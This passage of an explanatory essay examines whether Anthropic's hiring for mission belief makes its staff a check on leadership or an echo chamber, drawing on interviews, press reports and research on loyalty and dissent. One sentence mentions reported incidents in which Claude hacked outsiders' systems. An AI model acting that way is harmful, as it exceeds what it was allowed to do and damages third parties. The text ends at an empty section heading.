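# Hiring for the mission at Anthropic: internal check or echo chamber?

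## What is Anthropic's "race to the top", and what would it mean for staff to check it?

Anthropic is an American company that develops and sells access to Claude, a family of large AI models. It is one of the few companies that build the most capable current AI models. These companies and their models are known as the frontier. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders took AI safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

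Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholder returns. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, the host introduced the company as "mission-first", then put to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the cynic's objection that this is all marketing. Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 employees, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen towards $1 trillion by the end of the month. In its prospectus, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

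Anthropic thinks AI might end in catastrophe, but builds it anyway because of the race to the top, the theory that a safety-minded company at the frontier can push rivals and regulators towards higher safety standards. The company also looks for staff who care about its mission, and tests for this in a culture interview. Supporters expect such staff to watch their leaders closely, and to object or leave if the leaders stray from it. Critics expect them to help justify whatever the leaders decide. Which side is right depends a good deal on what the staff believe, and the race to the top is the most disputed of those beliefs.

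### The theory, step by step

Amodei restated the theory in October 2026, in the middle of a quarrel. A draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress had leaked, to an angry reception from safety advocates. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei answered two days later in a long post on X, which Constantin (2026) covered in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*. His post and the company's other statements add up to roughly this argument:

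1. **Be at the frontier.** Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". A laboratory far behind can publish excellent safety practices, but its rivals lose nothing by ignoring them.
2. **Show that safety sells.** An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to prove that careful development and commercial success go together, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".
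3. **Set norms.** Once customers expect safety, rivals have to match it. On its careers page, Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its principles and describes its aim as constantly setting the industry's bar.
4. **Gain influence over law.** Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called voluntary action by companies, and encouraging others to follow, "a no-brainer". He added that governments will have to act too, starting with limited rules. A company that already does what a proposed law requires is well placed to tell legislators that the law is workable.

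In the October post, Amodei also listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access to just a few partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei estimated that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Anthropic also supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He wrote that the company's biological safeguards are so strict that competitors sometimes cite them when selling against it.

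These examples are better evidence that Anthropic is sincere than that its theory is right. If a competitor can win a customer by pointing to Anthropic's safeguards, then safety is not a selling point for that customer, and the second step has failed. A defender could reply that losing a sale now builds a reputation that brings in business later, which may be true but is hard to show. On the third step, Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival laboratories do not prove that Anthropic caused them, because all the companies face the same pressure from regulators.

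Calvin also had a list of nine items, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced with Amodei's answers in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Four items concern scale: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business. Two concern looser safety rules, which he defended as necessary flexibility. The last three are things Anthropic told politicians or the public, including the leaked bill, and he agreed that the company could have done better on these. His remark near the start of the reply, that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised follows from Anthropic's "basic theory of change", is more important than any single answer, because anyone who accepts the race to the top will find much of Calvin's list unremarkable.

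### The premise that critics reject

Even if all four steps work, the strategy assumes that the world faces less risk with a careful company building at the frontier than it would without one. This is true only if Anthropic removes more risk, by improving its rivals' practices and the law, than it adds through its own models and by speeding up the development of everyone else's. Nobody can measure either amount, so people rely on their judgement about what would happen if Anthropic did not exist.

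Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, weighs the good the company can do against the harm in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He says frontier companies are well placed to do good things such as modelling good ways to evaluate danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He also says Anthropic plays a part in intensifying the race, shortening timelines and adding to risky development. He thinks the good outweighs the harm, and he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be".

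Others firmly disagree. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". CA23 (2026) grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but still judges the strategy deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic may end up with less than a month's lead in which to make its most advanced AI safe. Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, leaves open whether building AI more safely than competitors can be moral in such dire circumstances. He argues that whoever takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances, and that Anthropic has not.

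C may also have grown over time, because the first step has changed. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and quit in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think it should push the frontier forward. In *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), ABC News reported one group's finding that by November 2026 Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Zarkesh also doubts B, arguing that a company can hardly lead by example once it has alienated the people it hoped to influence. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026).

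### Mission, strategy and trust

When people describe Anthropic's staff as "believers", they tend to run together three convictions that can come apart.

*Mission belief* is the conviction that advanced AI is very dangerous and that making it go well matters most. *Strategy belief* is the further conviction that building frontier AI at Anthropic is a good way to serve that mission, or, in the terms used above, that B is greater than C. *Trust in the leadership* is the expectation that Anthropic's executives judge well and report honestly.

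Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, granted that his colleagues understood the risks well but described them as "locked in a race to get there first". In a post quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

Believing in Anthropic's strategy presupposes believing in its mission, but it doesn't require much trust in the company. Carlsmith comes close to this position. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and he prefers its attitudes to safety to those of some competitors. But he does not endorse all of its past behaviour or consider himself obliged to defend its future conduct, and he thinks the company has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment.

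Ivan Vendrov seems to have decided to join Anthropic in 2022 because he trusted one of its co-founders, not because they agreed on strategy. While weighing a job offer, he told the co-founder in a chat after lunch that government would act on AI far too late, and that any strategy had to rely on the market and civil society. The co-founder said this was wrong, that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and "They trust me." *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) identifies this as the moment he decided to join, though the co-founder had offered him nothing he could verify. Vendrov wrote the dialogue from memory, and he plainly cared how AI would turn out, so this is not a pure case of joining on trust.

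People often hold some of these beliefs without the others. Zarkesh kept his belief in the mission and remains confident that an immense care for the world drives Amodei, but he lost faith in the plan and no longer felt sure that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. People can also distrust Anthropic's leaders without disputing the mission. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the leaders walked back safety commitments and misled stakeholders, and that employees should therefore treat the company more like a normal one.

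### Drift and shared error

An internal check here means staff scrutiny that would change, delay or stop a leadership decision that deserved it. Blocking a good decision does not count, and neither does complaining while a bad one goes ahead.

Leaders can go wrong in two different ways. One is to drift from the mission, as Anthropic's executives would if they released a model before its safeguards were ready because a large customer was waiting. An employee who believes strongly in the mission is about as well equipped as anyone to notice this, since the decision conflicts with what drew them to the company.

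If C is greater than B, the race to the top makes catastrophe more likely. In that case, building frontier models at all is the mistake, and each successful launch makes matters worse. An employee who holds the strategy belief, however sincere and alert, will judge that launch by the same premise as the executives and reach the same verdict. Zarkesh describes something similar in himself. Yang (2026) reports in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* that he realised only after leaving how far motivated reasoning had shaped his judgement, and that he found biases harder to see when everyone around him was clever, well-meaning and biased in a similar direction.

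The same event can therefore look like drift or fidelity. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop development if it could not give enough assurance about risk. That looks like a broken promise to someone who holds only the mission belief, but it can look like common sense to someone who also holds the strategy belief, because a company that pauses alone hands the lead to a less careful one. In late November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay to training its next model, which the first person may find small and late and the second may consider a real sacrifice.

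Most of Anthropic's 5,000 employees cannot inspect most decisions themselves, so they rely on what executives tell them. Employees who trust those reports to be honest have little reason to check them.

### What an observer would see

Supporters hypothesise that shared commitment makes Anthropic's staff an internal check. The rival hypothesis is that it makes them an echo chamber, a group that repeats and defends its beliefs more than it tests them. People in an echo chamber rationalise decisions instead of scrutinising them, either by finding reasons after their leaders have decided or by giving reasons that differ from the actual motives. Thompson (2026) takes the second view in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, arguing that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

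Each hypothesis has consequences that an outsider could in principle look for.

| | If the staff are a check | If the staff are an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|
| **What objections are about** | Some go to the strategy itself, such as whether to train the next model or whether rivals really follow Anthropic's lead | Nearly all concern execution, such as timing, wording or the strength of a safeguard |
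| **Who objects** | People at every rank, including senior staff who hold the strategy belief | Mostly newcomers and people already on their way out |
| **What happens next** | Some decisions change, slip or stop before any outsider complains | Leaders explain, staff accept the explanation, and only outside pressure reverses anything |
| **Who leaves** | Few people, because objecting works; those who go name a decision, and colleagues take up the point | People who lose the strategy belief, one at a time, so that those who stay agree more than before |

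Some seemingly decisive evidence fits both hypotheses. Zarkesh remarks that not many people leave Anthropic, which could mean that objections succeed or that hardly anyone has one. Frankness among staff is ambiguous too. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that the company "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Newport quotes the post in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*. Few companies have senior staff who would publish such a thing. But the post did not ask for any decision to change, and the two hypotheses differ on whether staff get decisions changed.

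Agreement is the weakest evidence of whether staff act as a check, because good decisions produce it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten of the leadership's decisions are sound. Staff who act as a check approve 90% of the sound decisions and 30% of the bad ones, while staff in an echo chamber approve 90% of both. An observer who counts approvals will find 84% in the first company (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) and 90% in the second, a difference too small to detect in a real workplace. Nearly all the useful evidence comes from the rare bad decisions, where the approval rates are 30% and 90%.

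Those cases are hard to identify because people disagree about which decisions were bad. One place to start is the three items on Calvin's list that Amodei agreed Anthropic could have handled better: the leaked bill, a public comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. It would help to know, for each one, whether employees objected before Calvin did and whether anyone listened. Even this sample is biased, though, because leaders concede only the mistakes they can recognise, so it will leave out the race to the top if that is itself a mistake.

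## How does Anthropic select people who believe in its mission?

Selection starts before anyone at Anthropic reads an application, because the company's reputation strongly influences who applies. Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members had come to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks, so these recruits probably needed little persuading about the mission.

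The same reputation later drew people from rivals. Jan Leike, a well-known AI researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, criticising his old employer for favouring "shiny products" over safety. Fortune (2025) treats him as an example of Anthropic's safety commitment attracting top engineers. Other recruits' motives are less clear. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left Google for Anthropic in July 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) gives reasons other than safety why leading researchers change companies. They want computing power, a say in what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some also want shares or options, as part of their pay, in a company about to go public.

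### What applicants read and write

Anthropic lists seven principles on its careers page, the last of which is "Put the mission first". It calls the mission the "final arbiter" of its decisions and tells staff that none of them are bystanders. This gives every employee standing to object, which would support an internal check. But in the same principle Anthropic also praises the mission for letting people "act swiftly together", and an employee who objects slows everyone down. Anthropic doesn't explain there whether acting swiftly or hearing objections should take priority.

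Another principle describes a "high-trust, low-ego" organisation whose members assume good intentions even when they disagree. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the architect of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, also considers low ego essential in a hire. Assuming good intentions makes it easier to argue about whether a decision is mistaken, but harder to spot drift, because an employee who suspects that a customer's deadline drove a release has to question someone's motives.

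The wording of the mission also affects who can accept it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Someone can care a great deal about that benefit and think that nobody should be developing advanced AI yet. That person holds the mission belief but would have trouble agreeing to this statement, because it already contains part of the strategy. The race to the top is also one of the seven principles, so an applicant who accepts all seven has accepted the strategy too.

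The application form has also asked for 200 to 400 words on "Why Anthropic?", and in May 2025 the company was telling applicants not to use AI when applying, as Burleigh reported in *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants* (2025). The rule makes sense for this question at least, because a chatbot can write a sincere-sounding paragraph about existential risk in seconds.

Anthropic is more relaxed about credentials. About half its technical staff had no previous experience with machine learning, and some staff never went to university. It asks technical candidates what motivates them, and for non-technical jobs it wants a "genuine interest in the mission".

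### The culture interview

Every candidate also has a culture interview, a non-technical conversation about their values and their view of the mission. Daniela Amodei has said that the company has held these interviews "since day one", according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (August 2026). The Washington Post, in passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), found evidence of the interview in a May 2022 copy of the careers page and heard from former employees that even back-office and policy recruits had to go through it.

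Anthropic nominates employees to conduct the interview. A former employee told Axios that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. This lets them follow up on a glib answer, but it also means that candidates can face rather different tests and that interviewers can favour people who sound like them.

Anthropic's behavioural interview seems to count for a lot. In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information writes that most firms use this kind of interview as a sanity check on whether someone can work with others. People who had been through Anthropic's process told her that the company gives it more weight and focuses more on ethics. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants get through "unscathed", which could mean that most fail or only that most leave the interviewer with some doubt. In *Anthropic Culture Interview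 (questions and prep)*, a candidate guide from the coaching firm IGotAnOffer, Pelaez calls the interview arguably harder than the technical rounds and says that every hiring process includes it, whatever the role or seniority. IGotAnOffer sells interview preparation, though, so it benefits when interviews sound frightening.

For many candidates, recruiters also ask former colleagues and friends about the person's character, the same engineer told The Information. This may be the most informative step, because former colleagues can say whether the candidate stood up to a manager years ago or kept quiet.

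### If the stock went to zero

One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remember a milder version about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue, which fits the account of suggested questions. Two former employees said the question was not part of the interview in the past. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that candidates were getting it by 2025. Anthropic may have added it because the shares had become valuable enough to attract people who cared mainly about them, but that is a guess.

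The question is a reasonable way to raise the subject, but it measures belief poorly because an applicant loses nothing by claiming to be at peace with worthless shares, and the interviewer cannot check. One writer on Blind reported answering that they would not be happy and would want to do good while building a lasting business, and felt that the interviewer disliked this. A cynical applicant with more interview practice would have given an answer that went over better.

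Anthropic's staff haven't faced anything like this test either. Axios compares the question with two real decisions: Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts as a result, and it limited access to Mythos because of safety concerns. Both involved some sacrifice. But the Claude app rose to first place in the US app stores after the military dispute, and it isn't clear that either decision reduced revenue overall.

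The deeper problem with the scenario is that the leaders have already done the right thing, and the employee only has to go along with them. Dario Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, so in a sense the question asks candidates whether they would support him in keeping his word. A candidate who would loyally accept whatever the executives decide could answer the stock question perfectly. Staff matter as a check when the leaders want to carry on and an employee thinks they should stop.

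Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. This comes closer to what a check requires, because it concerns past conduct and gives the interviewer details to probe. Candidates can describe refusing to approve something dangerous, or a dilemma they settled without confronting anyone. How well the question works depends on which answer interviewers prefer.

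### Which belief do interviewers test?

Judging by the reported interview questions, Anthropic selects mostly for belief in its mission rather than in its strategy. The stock question is about whether a candidate cares more about safety than money, and someone who thinks Anthropic's whole strategy is wrong could answer it enthusiastically. A firm believer in the race to the top has more reason to hesitate, since Anthropic would give up its lead if it stopped.

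Some interviewers seem to test the strategy belief as well. A software applicant wrote on the employer-review site Glassdoor that an interview in September 2025 focused on why they wanted to work at Anthropic "vs any other AI company". The applicant called it "almost cult like" and found the hiring manager's explanation of how the company would save the world close to propaganda. This is one anonymous review, but the question it describes calls for more than the mission belief. Fear of AI is just as good a reason to work for a regulator or a university, so to do well, a candidate also has to explain why building AI at this particular company helps.

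A more serious allegation is that Anthropic rejected an applicant for supporting open source, which here means publishing AI models for anyone to use and modify. The applicant suggested this on a developer forum, and the post later circulated widely, according to Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online*. If the applicant was right, Anthropic turned someone away for disagreeing about how AI should develop, not for being indifferent to the outcome. The evidence is thin because Anthropic doesn't give feedback on interviews, so rejected candidates have to guess at the reason.

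There is less evidence that interviewers look for trust in the leadership. Amodei has instead talked about the leadership trusting its staff. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we try to hire people that we trust", so that he can speak to them without filtering what he says. This openness could help staff act as a check, because they cannot object to things they never hear about. But hiring for this kind of trust could also lead the company to prefer people who seem unlikely to make trouble.

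The evidence conflicts on whether Anthropic selects for readiness to argue. Anthropic describes its interviews as a "two-way conversation" and leaves time for candidates' questions. Pelaez tells candidates to expect to reason through AI safety, ethical dilemmas and their own perspective on the mission, which should be hard for someone who has only memorised the approved answers. Ivan Vendrov disputed the company's political strategy with a co-founder in 2022 and still had his job offer afterwards.

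One piece of contrary evidence is a text message in which an Anthropic hiring manager told a candidate, who did not get the job, that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The Washington Post saw a screenshot of it, according to the passages on Slashdot. The manager was probably joking, at least in part. Anthropic's staff tend to joke this way, and they call Amodei's regular talks to the company "Dario Vision Quests". But the manager knew the hiring process, and the joke would make little sense about an interview that mainly rewarded dissent.

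Both accounts could be accurate. An interviewer can enjoy an argument and still expect the candidate to broadly agree in the end. Anthropic hired Joe Carlsmith, who fears the company could help cause human extinction but thinks it probably does more good than harm. A better test of Anthropic's openness to disagreement would be how often it hires people who share his fears but reject his conclusion.

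### Offers and the price of joining

Candidates who pass get an offer they cannot negotiate. A source told Axios that Anthropic has a standard process for pay: "What you're offered is what you get."

In the summer of 2025, Meta was trying to recruit top AI researchers with enormous pay packages. Amodei said that many Anthropic employees were turning Meta down and that he would not match its offers, as Burleigh reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million payout* (2025). Anthropic was still keeping a larger share of its staff than Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

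Unlike the stock question, these rules can make belief cost something, because people who want the most money have a reason to go elsewhere and those who stay have given up a real sum. That cost has shrunk, however. Fore reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (2026) that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price at which Anthropic first sold its shares in November 2026. Someone who refused Meta in 2025 may therefore have lost much less than it seemed at the time, or nothing. An applicant who expects the shares to rise can also accept a fixed salary without caring about the mission.

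Amodei also asks people who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. At a conference in 2024, he described asking for a written document with a list of reasons. After this has happened five times, he said, the rival "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

This applies the race to the top to recruitment, where it may work better than it does with customers. Customers may want only the most useful model, but researchers like Leike will change jobs over safety, and AI companies can't easily replace them. The request could also affect the new employee. Someone who has just written to a rival explaining why Anthropic is better has taken a position in front of people whose opinion matters to them, and may be embarrassed to abandon it. It is unknown whether this has any lasting effect on how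 they judge the company.

### Coaching the believers and the rest

Candidates can prepare for all this. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that some spend thousands of dollars on private coaching or mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies. Aline Lerner, founder of the preparation company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that the expense makes sense if a few thousand dollars raise a salary by $200,000. Much of this money presumably goes toward technical practice, but there are also guides to the culture interview, and the stock question has been in the news since August 2026.

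An invented example shows how much damage coaching could do. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 believe in the mission. The interview passes 80% of the believers (320 people) and 20% of the others (120 people). Believers make up 73% of those who pass, so the interview works fairly well.

Now suppose the others hire coaches, which raises their pass rate from a fifth to a half. The interview then lets through 320 believers and 300 others, so believers fall to 52% of those who pass. If the believers are coached too and 95% of them pass, their share rises only to 56%.

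The arithmetic is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of belief after the interview = odds before × (believers' pass rate ÷ others' pass rate)

Before the interview, the odds that an applicant believes in the mission are 400 to 600, or 0.67. Without coaching, the ratio of pass rates is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, which raises the odds among those who pass to 2.67, or 73%. Coaching cuts the ratio to 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6. A much tougher interview that passed 8% of believers and 2% of others would reject nearly everyone, but the ratio would still be 4 and 73% of the workforce would still be believers. So even if the recruiter is right that few people get through unscathed, that doesn't show that the interview is good at finding believers.

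The share of believers among applicants matters as much as the interview. If the prospect of wealth attracts more people who do not care about the mission, that share drops, and interviewers have to screen more accurately to end up with the same proportion of believers. The table shows the share of believers among those who pass, again with invented numbers.

| Applicants who believe | Without coaching | With coaching for non-believers |
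|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 73% | 52% |
| **20%** | 50% | 29% |

### What growth does to the mix

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had 2,500 employees. According to Fore, it had 5,300 by the time it went public in November. If both figures are right, at least 2,800 people, more than half the staff, had joined in about the last nine months. The number would be higher if any of the original 2,500 had left.

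Amodei seems to have noticed the risk. In August 2026 a source told Axios that he had expressed concern about new staff coming for the money and not the mission. Later that month Axios reported a similar remark, also from an unnamed source, possibly the same person. Six months earlier he had sounded happier, telling Patel that the company had done "an extraordinarily good job" of holding together and that everyone trusted everyone else's reasons for being there. He could have said this in public while worrying in private, so his view may not have changed as much as the contrast suggests. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company also told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

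Amodei told Patel that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure that the culture is good. He said that with 2,500 people, you can't do this person by person. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour from a three- or four-page document about the company's models and products, the industry and world politics, and then takes questions. He also writes often in a channel on the company's Slack, sometimes in response to worries that staff have raised in surveys.

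These talks may matter as much as the interview. Amodei said that the leaders, and he especially, have to explain the company's strategy and the reasons for its actions. A recruit can arrive believing only in the mission and then hear the case for the strategy twice a month from the person most committed to it. Anthropic could end up with staff who believe in the strategy even if no interviewer asked about it. But Amodei also says that he acknowledges the company's problems openly in these talks, and a frank account of them is useful to anyone who wants to object.

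Rapid hiring could weaken both the echo chamber and the check. Beliefs are most likely to go untested when nearly everyone holds them, and a newcomer who doesn't may ask why the company is so sure that its rivals follow its lead. But staff only act as a check if some of them care enough to risk their standing or their jobs, and someone who joined for the equity has little reason to do that. If Anthropic hires enough such people, it could become an ordinary large company, where most employees neither strongly defend the leadership's big decisions nor see it as their role to question them.

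The number of believers may matter more than their share. If 90% of the 2,500 employees in February were believers and 60% of the 5,300 in November were, both made-up percentages, the number of believers would have risen from 2,250 to 3,180 while their share fell by a third. Executives who feared losing several hundred of them at once would still have to listen to them. The share matters more to a single employee with a doubt, who needs somebody on their own team to take it seriously.

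Which belief the newcomers lack also matters. Someone who joins for the money may not worry much about AI, but they have a financial reason to agree that Anthropic should build the best models and sell a lot of them, because that raises the value of their shares. Hiring many people like this would leave Anthropic with fewer staff who notice drift from the mission, without reducing the number who accept the strategy. Sceptics who care about the mission but doubt the strategy would do more good, because they could question the premise that leaders and most staff take for granted. An interviewer who presses candidates on why they prefer Anthropic to every other AI company is likely to screen out some of these sceptics, while applicants who want the shares can learn what to say.

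Growth has changed the company's leadership much less. Under the share structure in Anthropic's filing, the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, however many people the company hires.

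## Why might believers hold leaders to account better than other employees would?

Anthropic's staff cannot outvote its founders, but they can check its leaders by arguing with them, leaving, or putting less effort into projects they think are wrong. Supporters of hiring for the mission expect believers to do all of this better than people who wanted an ordinary job. Believers know what the mission requires, so they should notice when the company departs from it. They care enough to risk an argument with a manager. They are also hard to replace, which gives executives a reason to listen.

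The check fails if any of these is missing. Employees don't hold leaders to account if they spot a rushed safety test but say nothing, or if they protest loudly but executives would be glad to lose them.

Drake Thomas, who works on model training at Anthropic, noticed a change in the company's governing documents. In 2025 he paid Delaware $60 for Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which sets out who controls the company, and later put it online. An employee who cared only about the salary probably wouldn't have bothered. Thomas found a clause that was not in the 2023 version. As he read it, the directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, could not take some kinds of action on their own, possibly including firing the chief executive. He couldn't tell exactly what the clause covered, because that depended on an agreement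 with investors that he couldn't see, but it moderately lowered his estimate of the Trust's power.

### Loyalty and the threat to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) why committed members matter to an organisation in decline. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Exit is usually easy, and when it is, most people prefer it to voice, which takes time, annoys people and often fails.

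This is a problem because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. In one of Hirschman's examples, a state school gets worse and the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools. The school loses pupils, and the head teacher also hears less criticism, because those parents would have complained most effectively.

Loyalty slows this process down. Loyal members stay longer because they hope to put things right, and that hope gives them a reason to speak up. But managers can ignore someone who will never leave, so in Hirschman's account voice works best when members could leave but would rather not. Managers then know that the complaint is sincere and that the person will go if nothing changes.

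Other AI companies would be happy to hire many of Anthropic's researchers, and their belief in the mission gives them a reason to argue before they leave. One employee who joined in 2021 has said publicly that they would quit if the company crossed any of the lines they had written down. Writing the lines down in advance makes the threat more believable and makes it harder for the employee to decide later that a crossed line didn't count. Executives in this industry also know how damaging departures can be, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

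Hirschman also thought loyalty could sometimes weaken voice. People who worked hard or gave up a lot to join an organisation are slow to admit that it has got worse, because they would also have to admit that they did so for nothing. Once they do admit it, they may fight harder than anyone. Someone who got through Anthropic's culture interview and turned down more money elsewhere is in this position, so we might expect them to stay silent for a long time and then protest strongly.

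Leaving also helps an Anthropic researcher less than it helps a parent, who can get a child away from a bad school by changing schools. A researcher who resigns still lives in a world with Anthropic's models. Hirschman noticed the same difficulty among American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but stayed in government. The worse the policy became, the more they felt needed inside. A believer in the race to the top can reason the same way, because the theory implies that careful people should stay at the frontier. Executives who know that an employee thinks this way have little reason to fear a threat to leave.

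### When committed members object

In Hirschman's theory, loyal members have a reason to complain, but earlier psychological research suggested that they mostly conform. People who identify strongly with a group, seeing membership as part of who they are, tend to follow its norms more closely than others do.

The psychologist Dominic Packer (2008), in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, argued that there are exceptions. His normative conflict model distinguishes dissenters, who break a norm because they want to change it, from disengaged members, who break it to distance themselves from the group. Packer predicted that strongly identified members would dissent when a norm conflicted with another standard that mattered to them, especially when they thought the norm was harming the group. Bükün (2021), in *The Role of Emotions and Group Identification in Decision to Dissent*, describes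 such members as torn between the group's well-being and loyalty to it.

In simplified form, the model predicts the following behaviour.

| | Member thinks the norm is harmless | Member thinks the norm harms the group |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifies strongly** | Conforms out of loyalty | Dissents, to change the norm |
| **Identifies weakly** | Conforms when it is convenient | Stays silent or drifts away |

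The right-hand column is the psychological case for hiring believers. It also suggests that commitment can protect a group from groupthink, Irving Janis's term for when cohesive groups seek agreement at the expense of examining alternatives. According to the subtitle of Packer's *Avoiding groupthink* (2009), strongly identified members dissent about collective problems, whereas weakly identified members remain silent.

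Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, tested the model in four studies. They first asked people about past disagreements in their groups. Members who identified strongly with their group said they had spoken up for its sake. This is weak evidence on its own, because people like to remember their motives as noble.

Two experiments then asked some participants to think about how a norm could harm their group, and others to think about how it could harm individuals. Strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals. This suggests that commitment doesn't simply make people more outspoken in general. But expressing a willingness to dissent in an experiment is much easier than telling your chief executive to cancel a launch.

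There is also some evidence from workplaces. In *Loyal rebels?*, Dahling and Gutworth (2017) studied "constructive deviance", which means breaking an organisation's rules to help it. Working adults who identified more with their organisation did more of this, but only if they felt a lot of psychological discomfort, which the researchers traced to a conflict with the organisation's norms.

People who identify strongly with a group also have reasons to keep quiet. They want the group to be stable now and to improve in the long run, and these aims can conflict. In two experiments, Packer and colleagues' *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* (2014) had some participants think more abstractly, which favours long-term goals. Strong identifiers were then more willing to dissent than weak ones. An Anthropic employee trying to finish a launch by Friday is probably focused on the short term,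 and so may be less likely to dissent.

Rivalry may suppress criticism too. Packer's *On not airing our dirty laundry* (2014) concludes that strongly identified members criticise their own group less when they see it in relation to another group. Anthropic's staff almost always have another group in mind, because the race to the top is a theory about rivals. Public attacks on the company could have the same effect.

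Packer's theory is about attachment to a group, not belief in a cause, so applying it to Anthropic requires some care. Someone attached mainly to Anthropic might object to a decision that damages the company but accept one that helps it and endangers everyone else. Someone attached to the wider effort to make AI safe should object to both. On this view, Anthropic's interviewers do better if they choose people who would care about AI safety even if Anthropic didn't exist.

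Members also have to see the harm before they can object to it. The harm is easy to see when the company drifts from its mission, but the decision to build another frontier model doesn't look harmful to an employee who holds the strategy belief. Packer's model predicts that this employee will conform, perhaps more reliably than a colleague who cares less.

### A leader who needs willing staff

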